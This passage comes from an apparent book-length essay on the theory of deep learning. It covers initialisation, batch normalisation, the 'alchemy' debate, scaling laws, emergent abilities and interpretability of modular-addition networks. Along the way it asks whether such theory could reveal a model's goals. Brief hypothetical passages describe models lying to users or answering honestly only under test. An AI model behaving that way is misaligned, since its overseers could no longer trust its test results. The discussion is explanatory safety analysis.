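Suppose the inputs have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and the starting weights are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each product of an input and a weight then has a variance, the square of the standard deviation, of 1. Variances of independent terms add up, so z, the sum of 1,000 such products, has a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 31.6. The next layer multiplies the spread by 31.6 again, and after ten layers it has grown by a factor of 10¹⁵. Computers often store such numbers in a 32-bit format that goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and with 26 layers the signal would exceed that limit before the first training step.

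The remedy is to divide every starting weight by √1,000. Each product then has a variance of 1/1,000, so the sum of a thousand products has a variance of 1, and the signal keeps the same spread as it passes through the layer. The divisor has to be about right, because starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 would shrink the signal to a hundred-thousandth of its size over ten layers. The program uses the same weights to compute slopes backward through the network, so badly scaled weights make the slopes explode or vanish too.

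*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) credits this rule to 1998 work by Yann LeCun and others, and notes that it follows easily from the central limit theorem, a basic result about sums of random numbers. The 1998 date is a little earlier than the "six decades" after 1943 that Yudkowsky and Soares give.

This is a real mathematical insight that anyone can check by hand, but the calculation uses only the number of inputs and the spread of the random weights. The result is the same whether the network will learn chess or French, and whether it will end up with a harmless goal, a dangerous one or none. An engineer can use it to show that the signal will get through the network, but not to predict what the network will learn to do.

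Later research on starting weights does reveal a little about the trained network. Simon and colleagues describe what happens as networks become extremely wide. If engineers scale every layer by the square-root rule, training hardly changes the network's internal activity from its random starting state, but many tiny weight changes add up to a very different output. Theorists call this lazy training. If engineers shrink the last layer further, dividing by the width instead of its square root, the other weights have to move more to compensate. This leads to what theorists call rich training, in which the network develops new features that suit the data.

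Simon and colleagues reran a small demonstration of this, in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. So an engineer who knows the starting scale can predict whether the network will form features of its own, but the scale doesn't determine which ones. The experimenters recognised the three directions because they had specified the small network, and nobody has a known network to compare against when a network learns from ordinary text.

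The fixed function in each unit caused a related problem. Early networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It was a sensible guess because it is smooth and has useful connections to probability theory. But its slope is never more than 0.25, and at x = 5 it is about 0.007. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so ten sigmoid layers cut the error signal to a millionth or less, leaving aside the effect of the weights. The usual replacement, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative totals into zero. Its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the error signal there. ReLU sets about half of the numbers to zero, which halves their mean square at each layer, so engineers multiply the starting weights by √2 to compensate.

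Using ReLU also fixes the general form of the function the trained network computes. As long as the same units stay switched on, the output is a linear function of the input, so the whole function is made of flat pieces. But 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, and only training determines where the pieces meet and how each one tilts.

Some weights have tiny slopes that point the same way for thousands of steps, and plain gradient descent moves them far too slowly. Adaptive methods give every weight its own step size. In a simple version, the program keeps a running average v of the square of each weight's slope g, and divides by its root:

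w ← w − η · g/√v

If the slope stays at 0.001, √v is also 0.001 and the weight moves by the full learning rate η. With η = 0.01, this is a thousand times further than the ordinary step of 0.00001. If the slope keeps flipping between +1 and −1, the steps are also 0.01 in size, but they cancel out. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that Hinton first proposed the trick, in 2012.

The arithmetic shows what the formula does to one weight, but not why the method helps so much when billions of weights change together. Simon and colleagues still list it as an open question why adaptive methods, such as the widely used Adam, consistently beat plain gradient descent on large language models.

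### Batch normalisation and the reason people gave for it

Batch normalisation came with an explanation, and the explanation was probably wrong. During training, a program usually processes examples in small batches. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the mean μ and standard deviation s of its values across the batch and replaces each value x with

y = γ · (x − μ)/s + β

where γ and β are two further numbers that the network learns. The signal therefore keeps a controlled spread throughout training, whereas scaled starting weights guarantee this only at the start.

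Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015). They wanted to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a network's activations as its weights change. Each layer gets its inputs from earlier layers that are also learning, so it has to keep adjusting as those inputs change. They expected that keeping the distribution of inputs steady would make learning faster. With batch normalisation, they matched the accuracy of the best image-recognition network of the time in 7% of the training steps. Within a few years most deep networks used the method by default.

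Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps training by making activations more stable. They added random noise to the activations of VGG, a standard image-recognition network, just after each normalisation step. The noise had a different mean and spread at every step of training, so it brought back the instability that normalisation was supposed to remove. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than a plain network without normalisation, even though its activations were less stable than the plain network's. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

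The mean and spread of the activations may be the wrong measure of the shift, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a second one, closer to the idea that each layer has to keep readjusting. They computed the slopes for a layer's weights, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the slopes again. A larger difference meant a larger shift for that layer. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often showed as much shift as plain ones, or more. The plain version of a 25-layer network without any fixed functions between the layers showed almost no shift throughout training. In the normalised version, the slopes before and after the updates were nearly unrelated, yet that version learned far better.

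"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. If the slope changes quickly, a large step may land where the slope measured at the starting point no longer applies. Early in training, slopes along the path were almost a hundred times steadier with batch normalisation, so the program could safely take bigger steps. Other ways of normalising smoothed the loss and sped up training to a similar degree, although they made the activations less stable than in a network without normalisation.

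The evidence against the original explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. Smoother loss and faster training occurred together in these experiments, but that alone doesn't prove that one causes the other, and the networks were fairly small. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests instead that normalisation helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that the original definition of covariate shift was too vague to falsify easily. Santurkar and colleagues therefore had to define their own measure of it before they could test the original explanation.

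For about three years, engineers relied on a method whose standard explanation was probably wrong, and this didn't make their networks any worse. Even a correct explanation would have covered only why the method helped training, not how the trained networks recognised anything.

### Divine benevolence and alchemy

Sometimes nobody offers a reason why a trick works. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested a change to one part of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. This part normally multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second table. Shazeer instead used gated units, which put the input through two tables separately and multiply the two results together, number by number, so that one can scale the other up or down. A gated layer needs three tables instead of two, so he cut the number of hidden units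 from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same.

After 524,288 training steps, the loss on unseen text was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.633 with the best gated version. The difference is small but larger than chance would explain, since repeats of shorter runs differed by about 0.01 or less. Shazeer offered no explanation in his conclusion, writing, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

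Shazeer was joking, but the result was sound. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a similar reduction in loss, from 1.865 to 1.807, for the same gated version, while some other replacements for ReLU increased the loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 language model uses one of Shazeer's variants. Six years after his joke, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for the improvement as poorly understood, and tries to explain it by studying how gating affects the course of training.

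Researchers had already quarrelled in public about this way of working. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, told the audience at the field's main conference that "machine learning has become alchemy", according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). He was accepting an award for older work with Benjamin Recht. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the two explained that alchemy had produced practical results and that they had not meant the word as an insult. They were worried about the growing gap between the field's practical results and its understanding of its techniques. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern health care and public debate, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*.

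LeCun thought the charge both insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that attacking the field for its lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought the same attitude had done harm before, when researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years because no one could guarantee that training would find a good solution, although in practice it often did.

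In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and theorems that people could use to explain their insights to one another, not mathematics for its own sake. By this point he and LeCun disagreed mainly about tone and priorities, since LeCun also wanted better theory and Rahimi did not want people to stop building.

VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes a later critic named Gilbert, who objected that the engineering in LeCun's examples had been built on natural science. This is hard to square with the steam engine, which came before the science of heat. But LeCun's comparison has another weakness. Watt lacked a theory of why heat could do work, which is something like lacking training theory, but he had the equivalent of content knowledge. He knew what every valve and piston in his engine was for, because he and other engineers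 had put them there. The makers of a neural network lack much of both kinds of knowledge, and the history of steam suggests only that the theory may come later.

### What a theory of training would cover

Theorists have made progress in the almost nine years since the dispute began. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper by fourteen researchers, argues that a real theory is emerging and proposes to call it learning mechanics. It also says that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science".

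Simon and colleagues give an example of the kind of prediction the theory makes. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½λw², where w is the displacement from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is then λw, and a gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and w grows in size without limit. In experiments where every step used the whole dataset, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and hovered there. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now explain quite accurately why it stops there, but not why it rises in real networks.

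The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and tuning a very large model is expensive. Theorists worked out how the learning rate and the starting weights should change with width so that wider networks still form new features. Under their rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which already saves companies money.

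Simon and colleagues' other evidence includes scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, and simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. Most of this evidence concerns averages over many weights or examples. They chose this focus deliberately because they don't want a theory that describes everything. They compare their approach to the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

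An engineer who wants to know whether a boiler will burst needs the pressure and can ignore the individual molecules. A finished theory of this kind would also describe averages, but averaging may remove exactly the details needed to tell whether a network has a dangerous goal. A behaviour that matters in one passage out of a million contributes about a millionth of the average loss, so a theory could predict that loss very accurately even if it didn't predict the behaviour.

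Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. They divide the study of networks into a physics, a biology and a psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and a model's goals belong to the psychology, the furthest from learning mechanics. So even with a complete learning mechanics, researchers would still have to examine each trained model to find out what its features represent, which algorithm connects them and what goals, if any, it has.

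The theory might make that examination easier. Interpretability researchers assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, and a theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. Theorists might also use it to predict some of what a network will learn, as they have begun to do for small arithmetic tasks. Networks with different designs and starting weights often develop similar internal representations, which Simon and colleagues take as a sign that the data largely determines them. If so, engineers could use a theory of the data to predict some of what a network will contain before they train it. No such theory exists yet, and how similar the representations look depends heavily on the measure researchers use.

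## Scaling laws, which forecast error but not behaviour

Engineers can predict roughly how low a large language model's loss will be before they train it. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many smaller models. The forecast is worth a lot of money, because a company can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It is also a better test of the linking premise than the tricks in the last section, because it is about one particular model, while those tricks apply to any network.

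### A worked prediction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find out how loss depends on size and data. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (nearly all of them weights). They learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hoffmann and colleagues then fitted this formula to the results:

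L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what word comes after "my sister's name is". The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β control how quickly the extra loss shrinks as the model and the data grow.

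The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 is what a model would get if it gave every correct next token a probability of about 14%.

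The same calculation for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, gives 1.99. The two models took about the same computing power to train. Developers had been making their models larger while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens, but the fits implied that they should have increased size and data in equal proportion. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Knowing how to balance size and data was very useful recipe knowledge because it let developers get a better model for the same money.

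The constants are less secure than the general approach. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The three of them and their co-author work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13%. Their version is

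L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives 1.97 for Chinchilla. The two totals are close, but the two values of E differ by about 0.13, although E is supposed to be a fact about language itself. The fits also give different advice. The original constants recommend about 70 tokens per parameter for a model trained with Chinchilla's budget, and the new ones recommend about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used.

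*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) calls the formula "not a great predictive model" and reports that its errors grow with the gap in computing power between the models used to fit it and the model being forecast. No one can yet fully explain why the formula works as well as it does, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws from theory as an open problem.

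### What a correct forecast leaves open

Even an exactly correct forecast of average loss would barely reflect rare events, a weakness it shares with the averages in a theory of training. If the loss on one token in a million rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.000005. Yet a rise of 5 could cut that token's probability from 74% to 0.5%, and the token might be the one at which a model begins either a refusal or the instructions for making a poison. The two fitted formulas differ by about 0.04 in their predictions for Chinchilla, several thousand times the change in the average.

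The formula's only inputs are model size and the amount of training data, so it predicts the same loss for any two models that match on both and were trained on similar text, even if they learned to do different things with it. Models of very different sizes can also have the same predicted loss. With the original constants, a model the size of Gopher, which has four times as many weights as Chinchilla, would need about 750 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94.

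Those two models would probably still do about equally well in exams. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to capability when the pre-training data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or way of splitting text into tokens changes. So although loss is an average, it gives some information about behaviour, because it indicates what a model can do, at least among models trained on the same text.

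It is much less clear that loss predicts how a model is inclined to act. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Gopher and Chinchilla on two measures that are closer to dispositions than to skills. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla 43.6% without worked examples. Each model also wrote 25,000 passages without a prompt, which an automatic classifier rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, which is practically no difference. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but nothing in that figure indicated that truthfulness would change more than toxicity. Hoffmann and colleagues learned this by running the finished models.

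The forecast also covers only pre-training. Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from post-training, and even a small amount of later fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways its makers didn't expect.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, and one other measure, before the model had finished training. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the curve.

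The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the fraction of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in computing power, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one the report plots, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

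The method needs small models that solve a problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore forecast how a weak ability will improve. OpenAI suggested that the same law holds for every problem in the set, including those the small models solve too rarely for their pass rates to be measured, but the experiment couldn't test that.

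The trend can mislead even for abilities that small models show. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger. Extending that trend would have put GPT-4 below all of them, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI reported this alongside its successful forecasts as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. It did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders couldn't check the successful forecasts.

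*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues, had described this combination a year earlier, arguing that large models have predictable loss across a broad range of text but unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. Predictable loss makes a larger model a safe investment and so speeds up development, while the unpredictability makes it hard to anticipate what will happen after release. If that is right, scaling laws make the situation in the risk argument more likely, because they give a company the confidence to build a system whose particular abilities it can't list.

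### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which models seemed to gain an ability abruptly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped in the same way at 68 billion.

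Even experts can misjudge what a model needs to succeed at a task. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it saw one example first. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without any major design change, so the change GPT-3's developers had suggested was unnecessary for doing so.

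Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, its chance of success is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden takeoff on a chart. But the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

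They tested this on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong results, the jump disappeared. They also generated many more test questions, because a success rate of one in a thousand can look like zero on a small test. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the reported cases, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of 39 scoring methods, both of which give full marks or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability appear to emerge in small networks that reconstruct images, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

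Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of the BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they pointed out that this didn't explain the later jump in scores or let anyone predict the scale at which it would happen.

For arithmetic, the later work largely answers them. If you know how p grows with size, you can calculate p⁵ and predict roughly where scores will start to rise sharply. Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). Suppose a small model gives the right answer 30% and the most likely wrong answer 20%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer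 but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

A few jumps may also reflect real changes inside the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responds to the criticism of all-or-nothing marking by using only continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Several of these shift abruptly at the same point, which is evidence of some kind of reorganisation, though only in small models. It does not show that the many jumps that disappeared under better marking were real.

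Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument, that abilities don't appear suddenly, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. They drew smooth curves through results from existing models. Forecasting the next model requires first choosing a task and finding a measure that improves steadily on it, and Wei and colleagues note that we probably don't know the full range of tasks a language model can perform. People also often care whether the whole task is done correctly. A bank transfer with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a recipe for a weapon may be harmless until every step works.

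### Recent attempts to forecast performance

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores from loss systematically. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to use. The success rate of forecasts for a new model could be higher or lower than 39%, which is only the share of tasks with a regular trend.

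A trend that looks regular can also depend on seemingly minor details. Researchers comparing models trained on different text need to measure loss on a common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a question-answering test called CoQA. RedPajama seemed the better training text when they measured loss on web pages, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. On another test, scores rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, although both groups had used some of the same training text. The two groups had set up the test differently, and even the number of answer choices differed.

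Lourie and colleagues think better methods might fix this, just as people learned to train deep networks reliably after years of failure. Their data came from only two projects, which may share faults, but work from 2026 reaches similar conclusions. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that choosing measures carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge, and proposes replacing the fixed formula with a predictor that is trained on data and uses more than loss and computing power. If that works, developers may get better forecasts from a predictor that is harder to interpret than a five-constant formula.

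A developer could try the same approach on dispositions by measuring how often each of a series of small models lies to its users and extending the curve to the next size. This would have all the difficulties of forecasting task scores, and a disposition might also appear only in models able to act on it. Tests of a small model that can't plan, for example, can't show what a larger one would plan for. The curve would also describe only how often the models lied in the test, and models can give honest answers for different reasons, some of which may not apply outside it. Anything the developer learned about lying would come from examining the small models, since the scaling law only extrapolates from those measurements.

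A scaling law therefore gives makers a little of what they would want to know about a particular model. In Marr's terms, it helps at the top level, which concerns what the system does and how well, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm or any goal the system may have. OpenAI's programming forecast is close to the best case, yet the pass rate it predicts would be the same whether the model worked out each program from the problem or adapted one it had seen in training. The rate would also be the same if some of the passing programs contained a security hole that no test covered.

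## A network that adds numbers, taken apart completely

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers, then studied its weights to recover the method it had learned. They showed that the network calculates its answers instead of adapting ones it has seen.

### The task and the long delay

The sums were modulo 113, so the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

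The network was a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 weights. A table turned each input symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. An attention step, which moves information between positions in the input, combined the embeddings of the two numbers being added. The result went through 512 neurons, and a final table gave each of the 113 possible answers a score.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as one would expect from a network that had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers first reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking. To get beyond memorising, the network needed weight decay (a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step) or something similar.

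Nothing in this training setup specifies a method for adding. The network could not have memorised pairs it had never seen, so once the test accuracy had risen, Nanda and colleagues knew that it had some general method, but they did not know what the method was.

### Adding on a clock

The network treats numbers as positions on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. They sum to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This is the right answer, since 9 + 5 is 14, and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

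The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It can then add two angles A and B with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5 o'clock. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point with these coordinates is at 60 degrees.

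The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. Candidate 2 is at 60 degrees, the same angle as the sum, so it scores 1. Candidates 1 and 3 are 30 degrees away and score 0.87, candidates 5 and 11 score 0, and candidate 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only 3.2 degrees apart. The nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a tiny error could change the result. The network avoids this by using five clocks at once. Adding one to a number moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places, depending on the clock, instead of one. With 42 places, a step of one turns the hand by 134 degrees, and an answer that is off by one scores −0.69. But an answer that is off by 35 scores 0.998 on that clock, because 35 steps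 of 42 places make 13 full turns and a single place. The other clocks have trouble with different wrong answers, so the network adds up all five scores. If the clocks count equally, the right answer gets 5, an answer that is off by one gets about −2, and an answer that is off by 35 gets about 1.5.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the network in several ways. They began with a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the embeddings, and the later stages used five of those. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the combined weights between the 512 units and the scores almost perfectly. The clock formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and all candidate answers.

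The good fit doesn't prove that the network uses the pattern, so the researchers changed the network and measured what happened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines at a single frequency raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. Deleting the ten directions that carried the clock results to the final scores raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing among 113 answers.

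This is very strong evidence, and few trained networks have had anything like it. But "completely" needs some qualification. The formula does better than the network, so it describes a slightly cleaned-up version. Also, 79 units didn't fit the single-frequency description well. Three years later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier work hadn't fully explained how the units combine into one reliable answer. In a simpler network, they found that each unit gives a noisy signal, and that units sharing a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so that their errors cancel.

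Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues explain the delay. They measured how much copies of the network saved at different points in training relied on the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the clock mechanism grew steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. Test performance suddenly improved only in the next stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights.

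Anyone following the test scores at pass 5,000 would have concluded that the network was failing to learn a general method, although it was already building one. Schaeffer and colleagues removed apparent jumps in ability by scoring the answers in better ways. Here, the measure that changed smoothly came from the mechanism, and defining it required knowing which frequencies mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a change will come.

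The account of what the network had learned did later help people to explain why the training recipe worked. The same review describes a 2023 explanation of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. On this explanation, weight decay favours the general circuit because it is more efficient. The explanation predicted two unfamiliar behaviours, which experiments then confirmed.

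### The clock and the pizza

Small changes to a training recipe can change the mechanism a network learns without affecting its accuracy, so the recipe doesn't determine the mechanism in an obvious way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and used an adjustable setting to control the attention step. At 1, attention worked normally, while at 0 it was fixed and treated all positions alike.

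The clock formulas multiply values from one number by values from the other, and normal attention helps a network to do this. With attention fixed, the network learned a different method. It still placed the numbers on a circle, but then took the midpoint of the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint is on the rim at 30 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that makes 2. Each answer has its own line. The network only has to identify the midpoint's line, which Zhong and colleagues compare to finding the right slice of a pizza.

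The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. The score for a candidate at angle C is roughly

|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5, shrinks that score as the two numbers move apart. Using several circles makes up for most of this weakness. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

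Increasing the attention setting made networks switch from the pizza method to the clock method at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher in wider networks. Both kinds got every unseen sum right. Many other networks used neither method in its plain form. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers this fell to between 6% and 12%. Some arranged them along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

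An engineer who knew everything about the data, the task and the accuracy therefore could not have told whether a network had learned the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues have since mapped the boundary between the two, so someone can now make a good guess from the dial setting and width. But to make that map, they had to examine the inside of many trained networks.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks belong together because they all follow one general scheme. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when you divide by 7 and 10 when you divide by 13, it must be 10. In their account, the units at each frequency pick out a group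 of roughly suitable answers, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to all the groups.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the clock mechanism does not arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that units in the supposed clock and pizza designs responded in almost the same way. They also found the pizza's disc of midpoints in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

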